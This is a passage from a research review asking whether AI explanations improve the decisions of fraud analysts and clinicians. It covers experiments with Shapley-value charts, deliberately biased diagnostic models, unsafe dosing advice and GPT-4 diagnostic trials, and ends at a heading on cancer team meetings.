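| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s |

Approving every purchase would have been right about 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition, so a retailer judging by accuracy alone would have had reason to stop using analysts. But if frauds and honest orders had the same average value, approving everything would give a regret of about 13 percent, worse than any row in the table.

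With the score alone, analysts spent 28 fewer seconds per purchase, mostly because they escalated less often, and their accuracy rose by nearly six points. Regret hardly changed because they caught no more fraud. They refused fewer honest buyers, but that mistake is cheaper than approving fraud.

Explanations did not detectably improve regret or accuracy, and they slowed analysts down. Analysts took 16 seconds longer per purchase with TreeSHAP and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter than with the score alone. LIME added six seconds, which could be chance. Part of the extra time comes from the ten minutes counted for each escalation. TreeSHAP's extra escalations, five in 500 purchases, would account for about six of its 16 seconds. The analysts probably spent the rest reading the chart, and at least some of them also seem to have checked its values against the purchase record, which they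 might not do on a normal day.

The analysts still felt more confident in their decisions when they had explanations. They were "sure" 24 percent of the time with the score alone, compared with 27 percent for TreeSHAP, 33 percent for TreeInterpreter and 36 percent for LIME. LIME also had the highest regret, although the difference in regret could be due to chance. The same three analysts had liked LIME least in the first study, when the researchers asked different questions. A retailer that chose an explanation method by asking analysts for their opinions could have got opposite answers from the same people.

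Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) had already reported a similar result from an experiment in which people processed alerts with and without Shapley values. The explanations seemed to affect how participants made decisions but did not significantly change their performance. The model's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence.

Amarasinghe and colleagues had 500 purchases per condition, which gives a difference in accuracy a margin of error of roughly five points either way. Their results are therefore hard to reconcile with gains as large as those in 2021, but a gain of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed. Regret is harder to estimate precisely because one expensive fraud can change it a lot, as in the example of the $400 order. The researchers calculated the statistical power of their tests for decision time but not for regret.

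Technical benchmarks could also have missed some harm from the explanations. The analysts caught 49 percent of the frauds with the score alone and only 38 to 41 percent with a real explanation. Each condition contained about 75 frauds, so the drop is seven or eight cases and could be due to chance. But the catch rate was lower than with the score alone in all five conditions that had a chart. Explanations may have reassured the analysts too much, or the analysts may have become more willing to approve purchases as the experiment went on. They approved 72 percent of purchases in the first stage and about 86 percent with the two control charts, which came last. Because everyone went through the conditions in the same order, nobody can separate the effect of the charts from the effect of practice.

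Two other features of the study limit how widely the result applies. The model was unsure about all the purchases, and explanations may be less useful for uncertain scores than for confident ones. The analysts also pointed out that at work they get regular feedback on their mistakes, and with that feedback they might have learned to use the charts better over several months.

### What the control charts add

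The random and irrelevant charts gave about the same regret as the real ones. Regret was 9.0 percent with random features and 8.9 percent with the score alone.

The analysts could tell that something was wrong with these charts. They were less confident than with real explanations, and they rated the information on the screen lower than when they had seen the same data with no chart or score. Their ratings therefore differed between sensible charts and nonsense, but this difference didn't affect how much money was lost. A study that compared real explanations with nonsense and asked only for ratings would have reported that the real explanations were a success.

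The interviews suggest one reason the nonsensical explanations did so little harm. One analyst stopped using explanations that didn't make sense and reviewed the purchases faster as a result. Another kept reading and double-checking them. If experts can spot and ignore bad charts, they have some protection against bad explanations, but this doesn't show that good ones help them.

The irrelevant charts may have done some harm. Analysts who saw them caught only 30 percent of the frauds, about 15 fewer than with the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the results as similar, which seems to understate the gap. But the charts may not explain it, because the study made many comparisons and analysts saw these charts at the end, when they were approving the most.

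Two of the researchers, Chen and Talwalkar (2023), have since argued in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that general-purpose explanations are at fault. They describe a later experiment in which stand-in participants matched documents, a simplified version of finding reviewers for a scientific paper. Highlighting based on standard explanation methods made participants more confident but their decisions worse. Participants did better when similar passages in the two documents were highlighted, with no explanation of the model, than when they saw only the model's score. The equivalent for a fraud analyst might be a screen that shows the two addresses and the account history side by side. One of the analysts had suggested something similar, with all the important information in a single window.

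### Why the first result did not hold up

The two studies conflict less on explanations than they seem to. Amarasinghe and colleagues present the contrast with the first study, by Jesus and colleagues, as evidence that small choices in an experiment's design can reverse its conclusion. In the final version of their paper, published at the AAAI conference in 2024, they say the first study attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations. But Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant.

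It is still worth asking which change removed the apparent benefit, and some candidates can be ruled out from the published figures.

Switching the measure from accuracy to money doesn't explain the missing benefit, because accuracy shows no benefit either. Escalation also can't explain much, since the analysts escalated only two or three purchases in a hundred once they had the score.

The fraud rate is a more plausible cause, and the researchers give it the most attention. Analysts used to seeing about 15 percent fraud may judge badly when half of the purchases are fraudulent, which could explain the poor accuracy in 2021. But the 50 percent rate applied to every condition, including the one without explanations, so it doesn't readily explain a gap between them. The gap isn't simply an arithmetic effect of the mix of cases either. If the analysts had caught the same share of frauds and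 refused the same share of legitimate purchases as in 2021, but at a 15 percent fraud rate, they would have been right 72 percent of the time with the score alone and 78 to 80 percent with explanations, so the explanations would still have appeared to help.

The baseline, in which analysts had the score but no explanations, changed most between the two studies. Analysts refused 20 percent of honest buyers at this stage in 2021 and 12 percent in the second study. With explanations, they refused 10 to 13 percent the first time and 8 to 12 percent the second. Explanations may have looked helpful in 2021 mainly because the analysts did unusually badly in the preceding score-only stage, which covered only 200 purchases. Chance could explain that poor result, as could something about the analysts' first encounter with the experiment.

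The main disagreement between the studies is about the score. Showing it to analysts lowered their accuracy by 11 points in the first study and raised it by nearly six in the second. The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody knows why the results differ. A retailer that relied on the first study might have hidden a useful score from its analysts, or bought explanations to fix a problem the score wasn't causing.

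### Eight versions of the same chart

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues fixed one weakness of the earlier studies by showing participants eight versions of the Shapley value, or no explanation, in random order. Participants didn't know which version they were seeing, and practice should affect all the conditions about equally because the order was random. The versions differed only in what replaces a missing feature. The rest of the screen stayed the same, including the chart of the four largest contributions and the short written reasons.

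In other respects this experiment was less realistic than the previous one. Participants could only choose "risk" or "no risk", with no option to escalate, and the researchers measured accuracy instead of money.

The analysis of the 3,735 reviews used mixed-effects models, a form of regression that accounts for how similar one person's decisions tend to be. The models also adjusted for case difficulty and the participant's experience. Results for accuracy, clarity and confidence are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. For example, someone who is right 75 percent of the time has odds of 3 to 1, and an odds ratio of 1.19 raises those odds to 3.57 to 1, or 78 percent. Results for time are multiples, so 1.16 means a review took 16 percent longer.

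The brackets in the table give approximate 95 percent intervals, calculated from the published standard errors. Clarity is relative to the average explanation, and the other columns are relative to no explanation.

| Replacement for a missing feature | Accuracy | Typical time | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.16 (1.07–1.26) | 0.57 (0.46–0.70) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) |
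| The average value | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) | 1.17 (0.93–1.48) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) |
| Any value in the range, equally likely | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.11 (1.02–1.21) | 0.79 (0.63–0.99) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) |
| Values from one past case | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.01 (0.93–1.09) | 1.18 (0.94–1.49) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) |
| Values from past cases, each drawn separately | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.06 (0.97–1.16) | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) |
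| Values from similar cases | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.05 (0.97–1.13) | 1.23 (0.98–1.54) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) |
| Values from altered cases that change the result | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.00 (0.92–1.08) | 1.25 (0.97–1.61) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) |
| Values from cases with a chosen range of scores | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.04 (0.95–1.14) | 0.68 (0.54–0.86) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) |

No version of the explanation detectably improved accuracy, and two made participants slower. But the intervals for accuracy are wide. If participants were right 75 percent of the time without an explanation, the interval for the clearest version would run from about 71 to 84 percent. The experiment therefore can't rule out a four-point loss or a nine-point improvement, which a retailer would gladly pay for.

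Three versions raised the odds of higher confidence by about 50%, and a fourth raised them by less. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues say that explanations consistently increased confidence, but that claim is too strong for the other four versions. One made almost no difference, and the effects of the other three could be due to chance. They also warn of automation bias, or overreliance on a machine. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to worry about this bias, but to measure it, they would have to report how often people accepted the model's wrong advice with and without each chart.

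The experiment also provides less evidence about fraud analysts than its size suggests. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew a lot about machine learning. Only one of the five datasets, a set of real card payments, contained fraud. The others covered health risks in pregnancy, German loan applications, personal income and home-equity credit. For every dataset, most of the participants who described their background said they had no particular knowledge of the subject.

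The models adjust for whether a participant was a professional analyst, and show no clear difference in accuracy between professionals and other participants (odds ratio 0.94, interval 0.66 to 1.34). Because only five participants were professionals, the true difference could still be considerable in either direction. The main estimates pool all participants and datasets, so they describe technically minded people reviewing several kinds of risk better than they describe the retailer's analysts.

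### Do computed scores predict what people say?

The same experiment contains the most direct test of whether benchmark scores for explanations can replace people's evaluations. For each case, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked whether the explanation's computed scores, including faithfulness, stability and sparsity, predicted how clear the participant found it and how confident she was, adjusting for difficulty and experience as before. None of the standard measures was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

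Sparsity was negatively associated with confidence, which the researchers take as evidence against the common belief that shorter explanations are easier to understand. The direction is a little uncertain, because a lower number on their scale means a sparser explanation, so a negative association with that number would mean that sparser explanations went with higher confidence. Their reading roughly fits the averages, since the least sparse of the eight versions produced the largest rise in confidence.

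Setting the averages for the eight versions side by side gives a more striking result:

| Computed test | Version with the best average | How clear people found it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Zero | 0.57 |
| Insertion | Chosen range of scores | 0.68 |
| Sparsity | Chosen range of scores | 0.68 |
| Contrastivity | Chosen range of scores | 0.68 |
| Stability | Any value in the range | 0.79 |

The three versions that scored best on these five tests were the three that people found most confusing, so a developer who chose an explanation by its score on any one test would have picked one of these three. The version people found clearest tied for last on insertion. Eight versions are a small sample, and the computed scores varied a lot between datasets, so these results don't establish that good scores generally go with confusing charts. But they make it hard to believe that a good score reliably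 indicates a clear chart.

An important gap in the test is that clarity and confidence are opinions, which were a poor guide to performance in the second study with the retailer's analysts. Developers also shouldn't always want to increase confidence. A buyer needs to know whether computed scores predict better decisions, and this experiment provided little evidence about that because none of the versions changed accuracy enough for a score to predict the change. The evidence against using these scores as a substitute for asking people is therefore fairly good, at least for Shapley values on tabular data, but the evidence against using them to predict decisions is weaker.

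Chen and Talwalkar describe "SimEvals", a different kind of computed test that did better on fraud. Researchers train a second model on what the analyst would see (the purchase, the score and the explanation) to predict whether the purchase is fraudulent. The model's accuracy indicates how much this information could help with that decision. Chen and Talwalkar report that the SimEvals results in a trial with Feedzai agreed with the disappointing results from the human analysts.

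This is one success, on a question whose answer the researchers already knew, and they don't claim that the second model behaves like a person. An analyst with a minute to spare might benefit from a chart that points her to the shipping address, even if software would have found it anyway. But the test measures whether the charts help identify fraud, which is the analyst's job, whereas a deletion test measures only whether the chart matches the model. The fraud test could also have shown the retailer, before three people gave up their working time, that these charts added little.

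## Experiments with doctors

Three fraud analysts are too few to represent their profession, even if they review many purchases. Medical researchers have run experiments with dozens or hundreds of clinicians, and some have deliberately supplied bad advice to test whether an explanation helps people notice it. In most of these experiments, the AI's prediction changed decisions considerably, and adding an explanation changed them only a little more.

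### A biased model that reveals its bias

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The participants read vignettes (short written cases) about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

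Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw an explanation that highlighted parts of the X-ray. One biased model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, and Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that its explanation highlighted body fat. Another biased model's explanation highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

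| What clinicians saw | Accuracy, standard model | Accuracy, biased model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Prediction | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 77.4% | 63.9% |

The highlighted areas pointed to the fault, so these explanations would probably have scored well on a test of faithfulness. But clinicians who saw them regained only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased predictions. The 95 percent interval for this recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations could have reversed more than half of the loss or slightly increased it.

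A highlighted patch of body fat is useful to a clinician only if they work out what the model detected there, realise that it shouldn't affect the diagnosis, and then discount the prediction. The image gives little help even with the first step.

The averages in the table also allow a more favourable reading, in which predictions alone would do more good than harm if fewer than about 20 percent of them were biased. With explanations, the limit would be about 33 percent. That larger safety margin would be valuable if it were real, but it depends on two small differences that could both be due to chance, and on clinicians reacting the same way when errors are rarer.

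The experiment ran from April 2022 to January 2023, so a hospital could buy a more accurate model now, but its doctors would still have to spot the model's mistakes.

### Doctors choosing doses

Researchers can usually mark a diagnosis right or wrong, but nobody knows the best dose for many patients in intensive care. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured how much advice changed doctors' prescriptions. In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors each treated 16 patients for sepsis by choosing rates for intravenous fluid and for a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, the dose recommended by a system called AI Clinician, or that dose with a list of the features that most influenced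 the system's recommendation.

Compared with having no advice, doctors changed their fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour when they saw the AI's recommended dose, and by 85 ml an hour when the dose came with an explanation. For the vasopressor, the average change was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice.

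The explanations did not make the advice more influential, but they may still have helped. If they led doctors to follow good advice more closely and bad advice less closely, the prescriptions could have improved while the average shift stayed the same. The experiment could not have detected this without correct doses to compare the prescriptions against.

Several doctors said the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues, like Haufe and colleagues, worry that experts may reject an explanation based on a real but unfamiliar pattern. AI Clinician is also an old system, trained on data from hospital admissions between 2001 and 2012.

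In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, the same research group (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested plainly dangerous advice. They built a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 physicians assessed six patients, prescribed, and then saw a recommendation with four kinds of explanation. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves and made two of each physician's six unsafe. One unsafe recommendation was to give much more vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

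The physicians said they would stop 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out, compared with 29 percent of the safe ones. They said they would either stop or seek a senior opinion on 92 percent of the unsafe ones. This is good evidence that doctors can catch gross errors, although the conditions encouraged caution. The researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. There was also no time pressure, and the unsafe doses were extreme.

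Every physician saw the explanations every time, so this result isn't evidence that the explanations helped. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, looked for indirect evidence in the gaze of the 19 physicians with usable recordings. The physicians' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times per patient when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the increase was in looks at the recommendation itself. They looked at an explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference too small to confirm with 19 people. Here too, physicians' ratings of the explanations did not correlate with how much they looked at them.

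### Clinicians who respond in opposite ways

An explanation that helps half of a hospital's staff and confuses the other half could have an average effect near zero. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) examined such differences among nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, who estimated foetal age from ultrasound images. They judged 65 images without AI, then 65 with a model's estimate, and then 65 with an estimate and an explanation. The model compared parts of each image with parts of its training images, so an explanation was roughly that this foetus looked like an earlier one at, for example, 30 weeks.

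The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. The second improvement was not statistically significant, and practice could account for it because everyone saw the explanations last. However, Nicolson and colleagues compared the stages as if different people had taken part in each. A test that matched each person's results across stages might have been more likely to detect a real improvement.

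Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49 to 98 percent of images, while another's fell from 97 to 69 percent. Some participants became less accurate when they saw explanations. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

Participants who said the explanations helped them tended to improve, with a correlation of 0.74. This conflicts with the results from intensive care, where doctors' opinions predicted very little. But with only ten people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9, and this was one of many factors the researchers checked. A hospital also couldn't use these opinions to decide in advance who should see explanations, because clinicians formed them only after using the system.

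The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better by copying all its estimates. When they had explanations, they ignored model estimates that were better than their own more than twice as often as they followed ones that were worse. Their confidence in their own estimates rose slightly with explanations, but their trust in the model did not, and by the end they were less comfortable with the idea of using such systems at work. Some found the explanations confusing or noticed that the model didn't assess images the way they did. The task may have contributed to these results, because these clinicians had no training in estimating age by eye.

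### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

A doctor can also discover that a system is wrong by watching what happens to her patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, that tested whether they would do so. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients "highly sensitive" to a new drug and the other half "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

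The labels were meaningless, because both groups had the same chance of recovery. In the first experiment the drug worked equally well for everyone, and in the second it did nothing. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each group.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Chance of recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
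| Gave the drug to "highly sensitive" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to "lowly sensitive" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The physicians had enough information to notice the problem. In the second experiment, a typical physician left about 19 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated and learned that about 13 of them recovered. Treated patients recovered at the same rate, yet the average physician rated the drug's effectiveness for this group at 47.

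The labels explain only part of the mistake. Even without AI, people often come to believe in a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, and neither experiment included a group of physicians who saw no labels. The gap of about 20 points between the two ratings can be attributed to the labels, and it appeared in both experiments. In the first, the average rating for "lowly sensitive" patients was almost exactly right, so the physicians' main error was to overrate the drug for the others.

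Vinas and colleagues consider whether the physicians were behaving sensibly. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing about the disease or how well the AI had been tested. This could justify giving the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, but it justifies the final ratings less well, because the physicians gave those after seeing 60 results.

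The experiments did not test explanations. But if doctors struggle to correct a system after seeing the outcomes of 60 patients, a hospital can't assume that experience alone will protect doctors from a misleading chart that looks faithful.

### Language models as diagnostic aids

A language model can suggest diagnoses, give reasons for them and answer a doctor's questions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work on complex written cases either with their usual resources, such as reference websites, or with those resources plus GPT-4. Each physician had an hour to work on up to six cases. Experts marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026), the marks covered the list of possible diagnoses, the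 findings for and against them, and the next steps.

| Who worked on the cases | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% |
| Physicians with usual resources and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

After statistical adjustment, access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by an estimated 2 percentage points (interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 points higher than physicians using their usual resources (interval 2 to 30). Both estimates are uncertain. A hospital that knew only that GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent would have expected it to help doctors far more than it did.

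Nobody knows why the physicians gained so little. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The marking scheme may also have favoured GPT-4, which can list every relevant finding in seconds, while a physician with nine minutes per case leaves some out. To test these explanations, researchers would have to vary how doctors and the model work together. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) describes a randomised trial designed to do this, with a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on diagnosis.

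A trial of decisions about treatment and care was more favourable. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, researchers gave 92 physicians five cases and randomly assigned half of the physicians to use GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another review from October 2026, reports that the physicians using GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than the others (2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. The extra time may partly explain their higher scores.

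The results of the diagnosis and management trials are compatible, although only the management trial found a significant benefit. A true gain of 4 or 5 points would fall within both confidence intervals.

Neither trial isolated the effect of explanations, which would require another group of physicians who saw GPT-4's conclusions without its reasons. The trials are more relevant to accountability than most experiments, because physicians' scores depended partly on the findings they cited for and against each diagnosis, the kind of justification a supervisor might ask for.

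The trial by Goh and colleagues used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and newer models are much stronger. But *Augmentation or erosion?* identifies the trial as the most rigorous test of help with complex, open-ended diagnosis. More medical knowledge could raise the model's own score only a little, as with the chatbots tested on the public.

### What 23 favourable studies show

Most published studies of explanations for medical images report good results. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 found a positive effect, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found a negative effect.

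These figures don't show how often the explanation itself improved decisions. Ud Din and colleagues accepted two baselines, AI without an explanation and no AI at all, so a study could count as positive just because the predictions were useful. In one of their positive examples, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The surgeons were right 82.5 percent of the time without AI, 87.7 percent with predictions and 88.5 percent with predictions and heat maps. The predictions accounted for 5.2 of the 6 points gained, and the further 0.8 points from the heat maps was not statistically significant. So not all of the 23 positive studies found a benefit from the explanation alone.

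An experiment needs only three conditions to separate the effect of an AI's recommendation from the effect of its explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) compares the insulin doses eight clinicians chose for 40 patients with no AI, with the AI's dose, and with both the dose and an explanation.

When researchers have measured the effect of explanations separately, explanations have usually improved average performance slightly. The gains were about 1.5 points with Jabbour and colleagues' standard model, 2 points with their biased one, 0.8 points for the neurosurgeons and 1.4 days for the sonographers. None of these results is convincing on its own, but together they are what one would expect if explanations had a modest benefit that each study was too small to detect. Practice could also have helped the neurosurgeons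 and sonographers, because they saw the explanations last.

Some studies have found larger or clearer effects. In one cited by Ud Din and colleagues, explanations based on example cases significantly raised accuracy from 78.8 to 80.9 percent. In another they cite, of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations reduced understanding and diagnostic accuracy.

The quality of the evidence is uneven. The median study in their review had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60 percent of the studies as having a high risk of bias. In *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 31 studies of clinical decision support and found similarly small samples, usually fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations in those studies generally increased trust and confidence but often increased mental effort too.

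Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) had trouble finding suitable studies for *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*. Of the 274 healthcare papers left after they narrowed their search, 84 had no evaluation with users and another 39 did not evaluate the explanation. They excluded a further 18 because the participants had no relevant knowledge, and ended up with 82 papers.

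Greater trust is useful only if it is warranted, and explanations don't always increase trust. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* and found that explanations increased trust in five of the studies, had no significant effect in three and had varying effects in two.

### Why the results differ

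A study's result can depend on whether it includes wrong advice. Suppose each case has only two possible answers, and an explanation persuades doctors to accept 80 percent of a system's advice instead of 70 percent, whether or not the advice is right. If all the advice is right, their accuracy rises by ten percentage points. If half of it is wrong, their accuracy doesn't change, because the extra advice they accept is wrong as often as it's right.

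*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Studies that include errors are less encouraging. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment on chemotherapy prescriptions with 41 practitioners. The practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but were no better at identifying the wrong ones. Only six of the studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review explicitly tested safety, for instance by including misclassified cases. Two found that explanations made decisions safer, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

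Whether doctors catch an error also depends on how obvious it is. The physicians in the simulated ward stopped most of the extreme doses, while clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study often accepted a plausible but wrong diagnosis of heart failure. In a study that Nagendran and colleagues cite in their work on prescribing, only 10 percent of 50 general practitioners rejected wrong AI advice about a skin problem. By contrast, wrong advice had little effect on the doctors in the 2026 skin study, so even experiments in the same field can disagree.

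The type of explanation may account for some of the variation. Ud Din and colleagues found that explanations based on examples or medical concepts were associated with better decisions in several studies, while the evidence for heat maps and other attributions was less clear. Both studies in which explanations improved safety used designs meant to make doctors think again, one by adding friction and the other by presenting opposing arguments. But most imaging studies tested attributions, so there is much less evidence about other types of explanation.

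Expertise affects how much a doctor can gain from seeing the basis for AI advice. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment in which 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine and 106 radiologists assessed X-rays, some with marks showing the basis for the advice. The marks significantly improved the accuracy of the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) but not of the radiologists (p = 0.12). This doesn't establish that the groups responded differently, because similar effects can produce p-values on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. It's still reasonable to expect radiologists to need less help finding a shadow on an X-ray.

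The ultrasound model was much more accurate than the clinicians, so an explanation that persuaded them to agree with it more often would usually have improved their estimates. The same explanation could do harm if the model were less accurate than its users.

### What a written case leaves out

Vignettes let researchers present the same cases to hundreds of clinicians, but whoever writes each case has already chosen the relevant facts. A doctor on a ward has to decide what to ask and examine, and can wait to see how the patient responds to treatment. Nagendran and colleagues mention this limitation in their study of prescribing, where doctors chose a dose without seeing its effect.

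Doctors also discuss cases with each other. *Do as AI say* (2021), which gave physicians eight cases on a website, acknowledges that such a tool can't reproduce how colleagues exchange findings and opinions. A colleague might catch an error the doctor would have missed alone, or might repeat the AI's conclusion and make it seem more credible. The website also can't make a decision feel risky.

People who can't see an image properly in an experiment may rely on AI more than they would at a hospital workstation. Participants in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), a study of radiographers and students, used their own devices and could not return to an earlier image until the end of each examination. They were less accurate than the researchers had expected.

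Experiments usually include many more AI errors than a hospital would tolerate, because researchers need enough errors to study. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses omitted the correct one in eight of 16 cases. Seeing that many errors in one sitting may make a doctor suspicious, but a doctor who sees only one error in a hundred patients may have stopped checking before it appears.

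The simulated ward restores the physical examination and some of the pressure of a real ward, but doctors still see each patient at a single point in time and have no colleagues to consult. The same experiment would be difficult to run with real patients because no two are alike, and Nagendran and colleagues estimate in the eye-tracking study that it would need a prohibitively large sample.

Vignettes are weakest as tests of accountability. A doctor who follows bad advice in an online survey doesn't have to explain herself to the patient's family or to a hospital inquiry. Festor and colleagues had a nurse challenge physicians after some of the unsafe AI recommendations, with up to three scripted attempts to change their minds. The physicians changed their dose only 5 percent of the time. They faced objections, but the nurse could not investigate their decisions or impose consequences.

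## Studies of AI advice in working organisations

At work, doctors have to justify their decisions to people who can check them, such as a colleague who reads the same scan or a member of an inquiry two years later. Experiments on single decisions usually leave these people out. *Holding AI to Account* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2022) focuses on them, drawing on three ethnographic studies of breast cancer care. Researchers watched specialists doing their ordinary jobs and recorded how they made their decisions understandable to each other.

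### How radiologists justify a reading

In the British screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decided whether to recall her for more tests. Tiny white specks can be a sign of cancer, but hardened arteries and grains of talcum powder can look similar. The radiologists compared two views of the breast, used a magnifying glass, and measured suspicious features with their fingers. They also wrote down what they saw. On one form, the radiographer who took the images had noted the woman's pain and her doctor's opinion that it was muscular. The first radiologist added the word "new", and the second suggested a link with hormone replacement therapy.

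The first radiologist wrote "new" for a colleague who reads mammograms in the same clinic, though an outsider would learn little from it. Procter and colleagues compare this with the sociologist Harold Garfinkel's study of a Californian psychiatric clinic in the 1950s. The clinic's files lacked information that a researcher would want, but they worked well for staff who knew the patients and each other. Screening forms may also be read by someone who reopens the decision later.

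A fraud analyst's notes have the same two audiences. Her supervisor might need only "Student, September" to see why she approved a parcel. An outside investigator would need more, and would probably want to know what the model had recommended and why she disagreed.

### Marks without reasons

One of the three studies followed radiologists who tried a prototype that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Its developers intended it to replace the first of the two readers, but it gave no reasons for its marks. One radiologist dismissed a whole row of marks as on "innocent things". Another recognised a mark as a probable flaw in the film, because the computer often marked such flaws along the edge.

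Procter and colleagues call this accumulated experience a "biography" of the system. Each radiologist had only a partial one, based on memory rather than knowledge of how the software worked. The researchers suggest a shared, searchable record of the system's past advice, what users did with it, and the eventual diagnosis. A radiologist who found no similar case in the record would have a reason to be careful.

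A human first reader gives the second reader a judgement and some grounds for it. The software gave only the judgement, so the remaining radiologist had to work out why it might have marked a spot and then justify ignoring the mark. The software was supposed to save one reader's time, but it made more work for the other. It showed no improvement in real-world settings, and nobody adopted it. Procter and colleagues attribute this partly to the missing explanations, but the software also produced many false marks, and they could not compare it with a version that gave reasons.

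Procter and colleagues argue that even a more accurate system would need to give reasons, because accuracy can vary with the type of lesion and where the system is used, and can drift over time. They also argue that clinicians need an account of the system's behaviour to draw on when they explain their own decisions. This second argument doesn't cover every case, because a radiologist can justify a recall by describing a lesion she can see, however she came to notice it.

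The difficult case is when the AI marks tissue that looks normal to the radiologist. She can't justify a recall from the image, but if she ignores the mark and the patient has cancer, she will have to explain why she ignored it. This case would matter more with a system that detected things radiologists miss, so better accuracy could increase the need for reasons.

### The cancer team meeting

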